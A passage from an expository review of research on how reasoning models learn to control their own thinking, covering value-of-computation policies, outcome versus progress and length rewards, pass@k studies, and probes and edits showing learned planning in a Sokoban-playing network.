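4. To learn the weights, try one set on a thousand or more practice problems and record the average payoff after costs. Use the record so far to pick a promising set to try next. After enough rounds, keep the best set and leave it unchanged.

In the two-option example, $\text{VOI}_1$ is 0 at the start and $\text{VPI}$ is 0.045. $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ equals $\text{VPI}$ because only B is uncertain. Suppose the weights are one half on $\text{VOI}_1$, one half on $\text{VPI}$ and 2 on cost. The first simulation then scores 0.0225 − 0.01 = 0.0125, so the system runs it. If the simulation fails, $\text{VPI}$ drops to 0.009, the score becomes negative and the system stops, as the optimal policy does. These weights are made up, but they show how a simple formula can lead the system to run a first simulation that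 the myopic policy would skip.

The method was first tested on deciding when to stop computing. The system had to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a share price would rise or fall, and could first gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, with a penalty for each. The learned policy came within 5.2% of the optimal one at every penalty level and beat the myopic policy by 20% on average. When the penalty was very small, the formula that best matched the true value of computation relied mainly on the value of perfect information. When the penalty was 0.1 per piece, the best match was purely myopic. Looking ahead therefore matters most when the penalty for computing is small relative to the value of a right answer, as it is for a reasoning model working on an important problem with a large token budget.

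In another test, the system could divide up to 24 simulations among two to five options like B. In the last test, it planned a route through a branching tree where each place held a reward of 1 or −1, and it could reveal rewards, at a cost, before setting off. One revealed reward can affect many routes, which violates the blinkered policy's assumption that each computation concerns only one option, so the researchers had to extend that policy to trees. The table shows average payoffs after costs. For trees, these are divided by the number of steps in the route.

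| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning in trees |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for larger trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Always computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

In the smallest trees, where the researchers could compute the optimum, the learned policy reached 98.4% of it. This is good evidence that a program can learn control that goes beyond one-step lookahead and takes little compute to run.

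The deep Q-network, a general-purpose reinforcement learner that had to learn what mattered about each state, did worse than the myopic policy even after more than 200,000 practice problems. The researchers' method needed fewer than a fifth as many. Much of its success evidently came from the formula that people gave it. That formula also requires an exact model of how each computation will change the system's beliefs, and the exact value of perfect information, which takes exponentially longer to compute as the number of unknowns grows. Neither requirement is realistic for research mathematics.

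Callaway and colleagues also tested whether such a policy improves decisions enough to justify the time it takes to run. In their scenario, an emergency manager has 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Simulating the damage to one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. With 30 cities, the learned policy took about three milliseconds to choose which city to simulate next, and it led to better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly. Training took far longer but was done beforehand, and the researchers used the same weights for 10 cities as for 30. They expected the method to be most valuable when the same kind of problem comes up repeatedly, because the policy can then be used many times after it is trained. Reasoning models meet this condition, since one set of weights is used to answer a very large number of questions.

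Later experiments worked without the hand-built formula. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. In one task, it chose among two or three snacks. At each step it could commit to a snack or take a penalty to get a noisy estimate of one snack's value. With its weights frozen after training, the network tended to sample the snacks it had examined least, and with three snacks it gradually stopped sampling the worst one. The optimal policy has the same tendencies. On a planning task, the network learned something resembling best-first search, which keeps extending whichever route looks most promising so far.

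Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, gave a similar network 20 seconds to reach a goal in a small maze as many times as it could. A move took 400 milliseconds and imagining a route of up to eight moves took 120, so thinking left less time for moving. They built in the ability to imagine routes, but the network had to learn when and how much to use it. After training, it imagined routes on about 30% of its steps, and more often when it was far from the goal, where people also think for longer. It trained on 8 million episodes, with mazes drawn from about 270 million possible ones. At least 97% of the possible mazes were therefore new to it, so it could not have memorised when to think in each one.

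In both experiments, people defined the possible computations, and the networks only had to learn when to sample a snack or imagine a route. A language model also has to come up with the computations.

### A chain of thought as a metalevel problem

Even so, the metalevel decision problem describes a reasoning model fairly well:

| | Two-option example | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Successes and failures so far | The question and the text so far |
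| Computation | One simulation of B | The next stretch of reasoning |
| Stopping | Choosing A or B | Writing the answer |
| Payoff | The value of the chosen option | 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong |
| Cost | 0.005 per simulation | Tokens from a limited budget |

Researchers who train these models use similar descriptions. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) describe the standard "thinking environment", in which the state is the prompt plus all the reasoning so far. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) treat the next reasoning step as the action and give a reward only at the end. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides the process further, into single tokens, and the token budget limits how many the model can write. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning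 be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) uses a related model to connect the decision to stop thinking with the reward a system can expect.

The match is imperfect. The same network picks a computation and carries it out, so a wrong answer may come from a poor choice or an algebra mistake. The penalty for thinking longer also differs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward did not penalize tokens until the response reached the maximum length, so it did not favor stopping early on an easy question.

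The strongest part of the reply is that outcome reward scores the whole attempt, so a lemma that looks pointless still earns credit if the attempt ends with the right answer. Unlike a myopic policy, the training procedure doesn't treat the next computation as the last.

In the two-option example, simulating B before choosing beats always taking A by about 0.009 on average, so training on total payoffs favours it. But B's payoff is either 1 or 0, and this adds so much noise that it takes about 3,000 attempts for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. That is a lot for such a small decision, though DeepSeek-R1-Zero had about five million attempts in total.

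### Learning to search

When a reasoning model searches, it does so in its own chain of thought, so training can change how it searches. Training has less influence over the search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero's network learns to evaluate positions and suggest moves, but a fixed algorithm written by people uses those estimates to decide which lines to examine.

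Xiang and colleagues argue that models should learn this kind of search, which they call Meta Chain-of-Thought. An ordinary chain of thought, like a textbook proof, goes from one step to the next and leaves out the exploration that produced it. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line rotates around one point until it hits another, which then becomes the pivot. The solution is a few sentences long and needs no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. It begins with a line that splits the points into roughly equal groups, a choice that is hard to see the use of without knowing the rest of the argument. A model trained on finished proofs is given this step without the search that led to it.

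They therefore propose training a model on written-out searches, including dead ends, and then applying reinforcement learning. They describe the aim as "an optimization over algorithms rather than specific outputs", which is close to Russell and Subramanian's idea of choosing a program.

The choice of reward matters here. Suppose a model makes $K$ attempts at a problem, each time with its earlier attempts in view, and attempt $j$ earns $r_j$. Training can maximise either of these:

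$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[r_K\right]$$

When the reward is summed over all attempts, every attempt counts, and models can settle on safe attempts instead of exploring. If only the last attempt is rewarded, the earlier ones matter only for how they help it, so a model can make an attempt that will probably fail but will reveal something useful. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outcome reward also left room for false starts.

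In a small experiment, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on up to seven attempted solutions followed by a correct one. The model then wrote an average of 2.45 solutions for the easiest problems and 5.84 for the hardest. Making more attempts at harder problems is sensible, but it only shows control over how long to think, and the best version was just 2% more accurate than the original model. They also discuss an experiment in which a large model wrote several versions of a program, received feedback on each and was rewarded only for the last. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 27.5% to 40.1%, while supervised training did not improve it.

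In Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, a model trained on written-out searches solved about 1% of the problems that no hand-written search strategy had solved. Further training on its own successes raised this to 4% at most. Xiang and colleagues concluded that learned search was clearly more efficient, but found only weak evidence of new methods of reasoning. They also doubted that reinforcement learning alone could produce such reasoning in the models of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which appeared the same month, is evidence against this doubt, though its pretraining data probably included plenty of worked reasoning. Models have since solved problems that no one had solved before, including the unit distance problem. They may have used new kinds of search, or familiar kinds carried out faster and for longer.

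OpenAI made a bolder claim when it presented o1, writing that reinforcement learning "teaches the model how to think productively". In support, it showed that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. A better metalevel policy would produce this pattern, but so would greater accuracy at each step. The announcement also describes a case where a procedure outside the model did part of the choosing. A version of o1 entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, and wrote many candidate programs for each problem. The separate procedure then selected 50 of them to submit. The entry scored 213 points, whereas submitting candidates at random would have scored 156 on average.

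### What stays hard

Amortisation moves the difficulty into training but does not remove it. A network with fixed weights does a limited amount of work for each token. If such a network could always find the best plan for the NP-hard problems that Conitzer and Sandholm studied, at every size, while writing only a polynomial number of tokens, it would solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. If they are right, any such network must fail or approximate on some problems, however long it is trained. This limit applies to optimal choice, but directing thinking in depth requires much less than optimality.

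Training also has to find the rule. The definition of bounded optimality guarantees that a best program exists but gives no method for finding it. Russell and Subramanian proved their learning result for sequences of simple procedures and expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with richer programs. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model tries. If a problem requires five unpromising steps in a row, and the model takes each one time in ten, it will take all five in only one attempt out of 100,000. In nearly every group of 16, all the attempts will fail and the network will learn nothing. Pretraining can improve these odds by making the right steps more likely from the start.

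Outcome reward reinforces every step of a successful attempt, so a model can also learn to repeat the wasted ones. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, found signs of this in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. On harder questions, cutting its reasoning short and taking a majority vote over several answers often worked better than one long chain of thought that used the same amount of computation.

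Finally, a program is bounded-optimal only for a particular range of environments. Russell and Subramanian's learning result assumes that this range stays the same, which they considered too restrictive. A rule that suits one range may do badly on another, just as the table for the two-option example fails when simulations require more computation. Training on a wide enough variety of problems might produce a general procedure for adapting to new ones. The maze network adapted to new mazes, but they were all of the same kind as its training mazes.

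Recent models could still direct their thinking better, even on established benchmarks. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking as a failure to stop when the expected benefit of more reasoning no longer justifies the extra computation, and argues for controlling this while the model runs instead of building the control into the model. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave agents based on three frontier models an explicit process for deciding what work to do next. On four benchmarks, this improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. If training had already taught the models to choose their computations almost perfectly, the extra process would have added little. The agents that had it also used more of their budget, so some of the gain may come from doing more work. But deciding to use more of the budget is itself a metalevel choice, and the models made it less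 well on their own.

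## Whether rewarding final answers teaches a model to direct its thinking

A model can reach a right answer by a wasteful route and still earn the full outcome reward. On the shallow view, such a crude signal should produce habits that merely accompany right answers, but on the amortisation view, training should favour good control of thinking because it leads to more right answers.

### When training favours a thought

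A thought earns no reward and changes nothing outside the system, so it isn't obvious why a system that learns only from reward would think at all. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, the computer scientists Josiah Hanna and Nicholas Corrado ask when it will. They add thinking to the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning and call the result a thought Markov decision process:

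- The system is in an environment state $s$, such as a position in a maze, and a thought state $\tau$, such as the notes it has made so far.
- At each step, it takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. The choice can depend on both states.
- An ordinary action can change $s$ and earn a reward. It leaves $\tau$ alone.
- A thought action changes $\tau$ and nothing else.
- Every step of either kind multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, which is a little below 1.

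In a reasoning model, the thought state is the chain of thought so far, and the ordinary actions are the tokens of the final answer. Hanna and Corrado assume that rewards are never negative, because otherwise a system might keep thinking just to delay a penalty.

They prove that an optimal policy never thinks. Suppose one did think for $k$ steps before taking an ordinary action. Each thought multiplies the eventual reward by $\gamma$, so the policy would be worth only $\gamma^k$ times as much as one that took the same action immediately. The second policy would be better, so the first could not be optimal.

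But training does not start at the optimum. It approaches it by policy improvement, which works out how well the current policy does from every state and then changes each choice to whatever would be best if the current policy took over afterwards. Let $v_\pi(s,\tau)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average from a given pair of states. A thought that leads from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ can replace an ordinary action only if

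$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') > v_\pi(s,\tau)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the system's prospects must be at least 11% better after the thought than before it. Thinking therefore appears only where the policy already does better in one thought state than in another, which depends on how the policy behaved before training. By the same inequality, thinking stops when another thought no longer adds enough to make up for the delay.

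This rule changes one choice at a time, but the policy it produces need not be myopic, because $v_\pi(s,\tau')$ includes whatever the current policy does next, including further thinking. In the two-option example, A is worth 0.7 for certain and B looks better only after two successful simulations. The initial policy always chooses immediately. The first round of improvement doesn't add the first simulation, because that simulation can't change the choice by itself. But it does add a simulation in the state after one success, where another success would change the choice to B. In the second round, the first simulation can lead to a state where the policy runs another simulation, so it is now worth running. After two rounds of one-step lookahead during training, the policy acts as if it looked two steps ahead.

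That works because the procedure evaluates every state, including ones the policy never reaches. A reasoning model learns only from its own attempts, so it has to take the unpromising first step by chance before it can learn what to do next.

### Why thinking lasts

Hanna and Corrado illustrate their theorem with a row of ten positions and a reward at the far right. In one of two thought states, the untrained policy always walks left, and in the other it always walks right. After one round of improvement, a system in the walk-left state switches to the walk-right state and then walks to the reward. After four rounds, it walks directly right when it is near the reward but still thinks first when it is far away, and after ten rounds it no longer thinks.

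The policy learns the direct route backwards from the reward. Once it moves right from one position, moving right becomes the best choice in the position before it, and thinking first reduces the reward by a tenth with no benefit. Thinking helps while the system's immediate responses are bad, and training then replaces it with better immediate responses.

If that happened to reasoning models, they would end up answering at once. But two assumptions behind the result don't hold for them. One is that the reward is discounted, so it shrinks with each token. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was not, so an answer given after a thought was worth as much as the same answer given immediately, and the reward did not favor skipping the thought.

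The other is that a policy can be any rule, even one that stores the best action for every state. There are about $5.9 \times 10^{19}$ ways to pick five four-digit numbers in order, and no network can store all their sums. A network could learn to add instead, but it does only a limited amount of work per token, and some questions need more. The best policy the network can carry out may therefore include thinking, however long training continues. This is bounded optimality again, with the network as the machine. Hanna and Corrado mention limited capacity only as a subject for future work, suggesting that thinking might let a system quickly put its existing abilities to new uses.

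The researchers tested whether language models meet the theorem's condition. They gave 11 open models 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers, with and without intermediate steps before the answer. The steps helped every model. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rose from 0.9% correct to 95.2%, and the smallest improvement was from 0.3% to 28.5%. However, the researchers wrote the steps into the prompt, including the correct sum of the first four numbers, so the models had only one addition left to do. They also did no reinforcement learning on these models. The test shows that the right thoughts make a correct answer more likely, which is a condition for training to reinforce them, but it doesn't show that a model would come up with those thoughts itself.

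### No price on tokens

Plain outcome reward does not penalize tokens below the maximum length, so a right answer gets the same reward after 30,000 tokens as after 500. In the two-option example, there would never be a reason to stop simulating if simulations had no penalty. Training with plain outcome reward likewise gives a reasoning model little incentive to be brief, except that further thinking may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

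The usual formula also has an odd bias, mildly favouring short right attempts and long wrong ones. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, which averages its adjustments over the tokens in an attempt. This form therefore discourages each token in a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens only a tenth as strongly as each token in a wrong attempt of 1,000. It reinforces each token in a right attempt more strongly when the attempt is short.

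Qu and colleagues propose a way to measure the waste. They divide a chain of thought into episodes, stretches of reasoning that end where the model writes something like "Wait" or "Alternatively". After each episode they can cut the chain off, make the model answer at once and see how often it is right. Let $J_j$ be that success rate after $j$ episodes, and $J_j^*$ the best rate that any model fine-tuned from the same base could reach with $j$ episodes. The cumulative regret over $k$ episodes is

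$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \left(J_j^* - J_j\right)\right]$$

Suppose two models both reach 90% at their fourth measurement. The first measures 30%, 60% and 80% along the way, while the second stays at 30% until the last episode. The outcome reward is the same for both, but their regret, the total shortfall from 100% across the four measurements, is 1.4 for the first and 2.2 for the second.

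Nobody knows the true $J_j^*$, and Qu and colleagues use an ideal of 100% from the start in their experiments. This rates steady progress above a late breakthrough even when no faster route exists. That may suit competition problems, but it would unfairly penalize a proof like the unit distance one, where an early step shows no benefit until the argument is nearly complete.

They applied the cut-off test to the 32-billion-parameter model whose long chains often lost to majority votes over shortened ones. When its chains had 6 to 10 episodes, each episode brought it closer to the right answer. When they had 41 to 45, accuracy did not rise from one episode to the next and sometimes fell. Longer chains tend to go with harder problems, so some stalling is natural, but the majority votes show that the model had useful information it did not use. This model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning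 it was trained on that model's outputs. Its wandering may therefore be partly imitation, and it is only indirect evidence about models trained directly on outcome reward.

### Rewards for progress, brevity and persistence

To discourage aimless episodes, Qu and colleagues developed meta reinforcement fine-tuning, which adds a bonus for progress. Progress is how much an episode raises the chance of a right answer if the model stops right after it. This is nearly the myopic value of a computation, but with no penalty for the computation used. In the two-option example, the first simulation would earn no bonus, although the outcome reward could still credit it if the whole attempt did well.

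Their reinforcement-learning version is less short-sighted than the definition. It cuts a chain at a random episode, samples some attempts that answer there and others that continue reasoning, and compares the results. This gives the model direct practice at deciding whether to continue. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of math problems for two small models that had already learned to reason.

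| Further training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Outcome reward | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Outcome reward with a length penalty | 50.8% | Not tested |
| Outcome reward with a progress bonus | 55.9% | 47.1% |

The gains are small, though the bonus produced at least twice the gain from outcome reward. It also made the models 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient with tokens as outcome reward did, and regret stayed lowest with the bonus even when the researchers forced the models to continue to twice the length used in training. The length penalty did harm. Penalizing thinking without regard to what it achieves can make a model stop too soon.

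De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, take their reward straight from the value of computation. For a question $x$ with right answer $y$, a chain of thought $z$ with $\ell(z)$ tokens scores

$$R(z) = \log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \kappa\,\ell(z)$$

The first two terms measure how much the chain increases the model's log probability of the right answer, and $\kappa$ is the penalty per token. The whole chain gets one score, so steps that help only in combination still count. The model writes four chains for each question. The researchers discard those that score below the question's average and fine-tune the original model on the rest. They repeat this five times.

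STaR fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning chains that reached right answers. Compared with STaR, the method's reward made output 23% shorter for a 3-billion-parameter model and 32% shorter for an 8-billion-parameter one, with slightly higher accuracy, on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. Compared with prompting the untrained models with worked examples, the reductions were 35% and 42%.

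A model that had only learned to write less would show the same savings, so De Sabbata and colleagues separated out the questions that the original model could answer without reasoning. The smaller model's reasoning chains were 50% shorter on these than on the other questions, compared with 34% shorter with STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36% with both methods. There is therefore good evidence of better adaptation in the smaller model, but none in the larger one, which had apparently just become briefer overall. On an unfamiliar set of exam questions, the savings were still 28% to 36%, but the larger model scored 36.4%, compared with 40.2% with STaR, a drop that may be due to chance.

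Wang and colleagues worry more that models stop too soon. If a model has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of ending its answer at each token, the chance that it reaches length $L$ is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{L-1}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it would write 8,000 tokens only about once in 3,000 attempts, so training could seldom reward anything it found at that length. They call this the "Shallow Exploration Trap". The limit isn't fixed, because training can also lower $\varepsilon$, as the steadily lengthening chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1-Zero show. But they found that length and accuracy levelled off together under GRPO.

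The remedy deducts points from a wrong answer if it is shorter than a target length, and leaves the reward for right answers unchanged. The target is somewhat longer than the original model's answer to the same question, and a wrong answer that falls 3,000 tokens short loses 0.1 points. When this was the only penalty, the model reached the target partly by repeating itself, so a second penalty applies when the same ten-token sequence keeps recurring.

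With both penalties, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 53.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for a strong version of ordinary outcome training. A further stage with a higher length limit raised the average to 56.3%. Wang and colleagues also counted more backtracking in a sample of the model's reasoning, 121 instances instead of 103. The penalty depends on whether the answer is wrong, but the model has no answer key to check while it works. It could respond with good control, by persisting when it has reason to doubt its answer, or with a cruder habit of thinking longer about everything, and either could produce the higher average scores.

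So rewarding final answers evidently does not teach control of thinking well, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. This supports the shallow view less than one might expect, because all three improvements came from changing the training, and none of the resulting models calculates the value of its next thought when it answers a question. But the experiments mostly concern whether models learn how long to think, which is a separate question from whether they learn how to search.

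### Skills that were there before

Hanna and Corrado also trained a small network to move around a grid of 25 squares, and the experiment suggests where search strategies might come from. In pretraining, the network imitated a player that repeatedly announced "A" or "B" and then headed for the matching corner. The announcements had no effect on the grid, so they could serve as thoughts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the network for visiting one corner and then the other, which it had never practised as a single task.

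The network learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. A copy that could not output letters took far longer to learn the task, and networks without pretraining never learned it. Reinforcement learning had not taught the network either skill, but it did teach the network a new strategy, which was to trigger the existing skills in the right order.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a similar dependence in language models. They trained two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, the number game that Xiang and colleagues used. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

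The researchers had another model look for four kinds of behaviour in the transcripts: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether this explained the gap, they fine-tuned Llama on example solutions containing these behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text did not produce this improvement, so the extra tokens alone were not enough.

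Examples that contained the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama first needed to learn ways of searching, and it could then learn from outcome reward when to use them. Continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen for these behaviours also produced the effect.

When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened the other two. When the examples paired backtracking with only one of those two, the model kept using both behaviours in the pair. This is consistent with training favouring a behaviour according to how much it adds to the others, although a game with four small numbers offers few chances to set useful subgoals.

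Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts (for example, that a product was too high) and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Counting words like "wait" can therefore also miss control that the model no longer puts into words.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. This is evidence against the idea that outcome reward creates control from nothing. But the amortisation view doesn't depend on where a model's strategies come from. A model can learn far-sighted strategies from the worked solutions that people wrote in its pretraining data.

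### Success over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) pose a larger challenge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in $k$ attempts, which reveals abilities that a single attempt usually misses. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

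In mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The same pattern developed during training, as this table shows for Qwen2.5-7B on competition-style mathematics.

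| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Guessing could distort such figures. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers below 1,000, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They found at least one valid chain of thought for five of six hard AIME problems that the base model had solved. The pattern also held in programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

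They also argued that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. On one year's AIME, the trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, all of which were among the 23 that the base model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but this test used only two problems. Distillation from a stronger model, however, raised success at every number of attempts, so the stronger model's reasoning could evidently add something that reward had not.

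This is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning, as run in these experiments, invents new ways of searching. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that training improves control. A metalevel policy chooses a good line of thought from many possible ones, and the rise in single-attempt success rate from 9.9% to 42.5% means that the trained model chooses well far more often. The base model's advantage with 256 attempts also depends on someone with an answer key picking out the successful one. On an open problem, there is no answer key, so the model has to recognise a promising line itself.

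The table contains better support for the shallow view. Between steps 150 and 450, success with one attempt rose by 16.4 percentage points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on new ones, so most of what the model learned in that period did not transfer. Its attempts also became somewhat less varied, and a model that has stopped trying unusual approaches will have trouble when a new task needs one.

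In principle, selection could still lead to success on problems far beyond the base model. If a problem needs five unpromising steps and the model takes each one 10% of the time, it has about a 0.3% chance of taking all five in at least one of 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raised the chance of taking each step to 50%, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Better choices at each step would then raise scores with many attempts as well as with one. Yue and colleagues did not see this, so any such gains in their models must have been smaller than the losses from reduced variety. They tested fairly small models and left open whether much more training would change the result.

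### Longer training and a little teaching

The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found may be due to training that was too short. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), in its survey of earlier work, credits a study called ProRL with showing that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can make more problems solvable. If that holds widely, the ceiling belongs to a particular amount of training, and proponents of the amortisation view can expect more from longer runs.

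Cai and colleagues themselves blame the choice of problems. Ordinary training gets no signal from problems on which every attempt fails, yet those are the ones that would extend the model's range. Their method has three stages:

1. Give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how soon it succeeds.
2. Choose 10 problems that it solves only rarely and 10 that are just out of reach. Fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to them, which include self-reflection and several lines of attack.
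3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

The team ran these stages three times with each of five models. On average, the success rate within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model failed on a test problem, the new method solved 226, but it failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

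The effect of ordinary training varied widely around the average. Training raised the success rate within 256 attempts by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for a Llama model. So reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve, even without a teacher.

Some of the scores look suspicious, however. Before the new training, one of the five models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, solved only 16.7% of one year's AIME problems with 256 attempts at each. Blind guessing would solve about 23% on average with that many attempts. Qu and colleagues found that a much smaller distilled model solved 28.7% on the same competition with a single attempt per problem. Many attempts in the newer experiment probably ended without a readable answer, perhaps because they reached the length limit. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish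 within the limit, which is a useful kind of control but not a new way to search.

If the rest of the improvement is real, a few dozen worked solutions can help a model solve problems that it would not have learned to solve from reward alone. The comparison doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from that of the better choice of training problems. This matters most for the leading models, which have no stronger model to learn from. They have to get their strategies from human writing, other models' work or their own attempts, and experiments on models with a few billion parameters cannot show how much the leading models can learn from their own attempts.

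## What has been found inside trained networks: plans, search and their depth

A network that follows good habits can give the same answers as one that weighs several possible futures, so test scores rarely show which kind of network training has produced. Researchers can sometimes tell by examining a network's activations, the numbers it calculates while producing an output, and by changing those numbers to see how its behaviour responds. If the amortisation view is right, they should find mechanisms for looking ahead that nobody programmed, while on the shallow view any such mechanisms should look only a few steps ahead.

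### Plans, search and two kinds of evidence

A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search means generating several plans, working out where each would lead and choosing the best. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* because a network can have a plan without having searched for it. For example, someone who always takes the same road home knows every turn in advance without comparing routes.

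To look for a plan, researchers often train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts something from the network's activations, such as where a game piece will go next. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Michael Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, although counting in twos takes no planning.

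Interventions provide stronger evidence. Researchers change the activations to encode a different plan, then check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. If it does, the network was using those activations to decide what to do.

### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The game is PSPACE-complete, so almost certainly no fast method solves every level.

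Programs for such puzzles usually combine a model of the rules with a search algorithm. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network with neither built in. It has three layers of a standard type that keep a memory for each square of the grid, and it runs through them three times before each move. After reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a design built to simulate future moves.

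Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from modest amounts of data and do better with more time to think. To test the last of these, they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, although it received no new information while it waited. A simpler network, whose memory was not laid out like the grid, did not improve.

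The team also compared a larger version of the network with a conventional tree search on the hardest levels. The results show the kind of trade-off amortisation offers between speed and success rate. The network solved 80% of the levels in under 48 minutes, while the tree search, guided by a small trained network, solved 94% but took ten hours.

None of this shows what the network does during the extra steps, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy, with 1.29 million parameters, and a probe to predict, for every square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Fifty steps covers most levels from start to finish, since the median solution to the training levels takes 30.

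They then edited the plan. Let $h$ be the activations at a square, and $p$ the probe's weights for a direction, say "up". The probe's score for "up" is $h \cdot p$, and the smallest change that raises this score to a chosen level $\alpha$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. On average, the box then moved in the new direction 49% of the time. Many of the failures were edits that would have pushed a box somewhere useless, such as against a wall where it would get stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing such a deadlock, the figure rose to 82.5%. If they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

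Another probe predicted the player's movements fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 on a standard measure, compared with 86 for the box probe. But editing the activations along the probe's weights changed those movements only 7% of the time, so accurate prediction is not enough to show that the network uses the information to choose its moves. The plan that drives the network's play is mainly about boxes.

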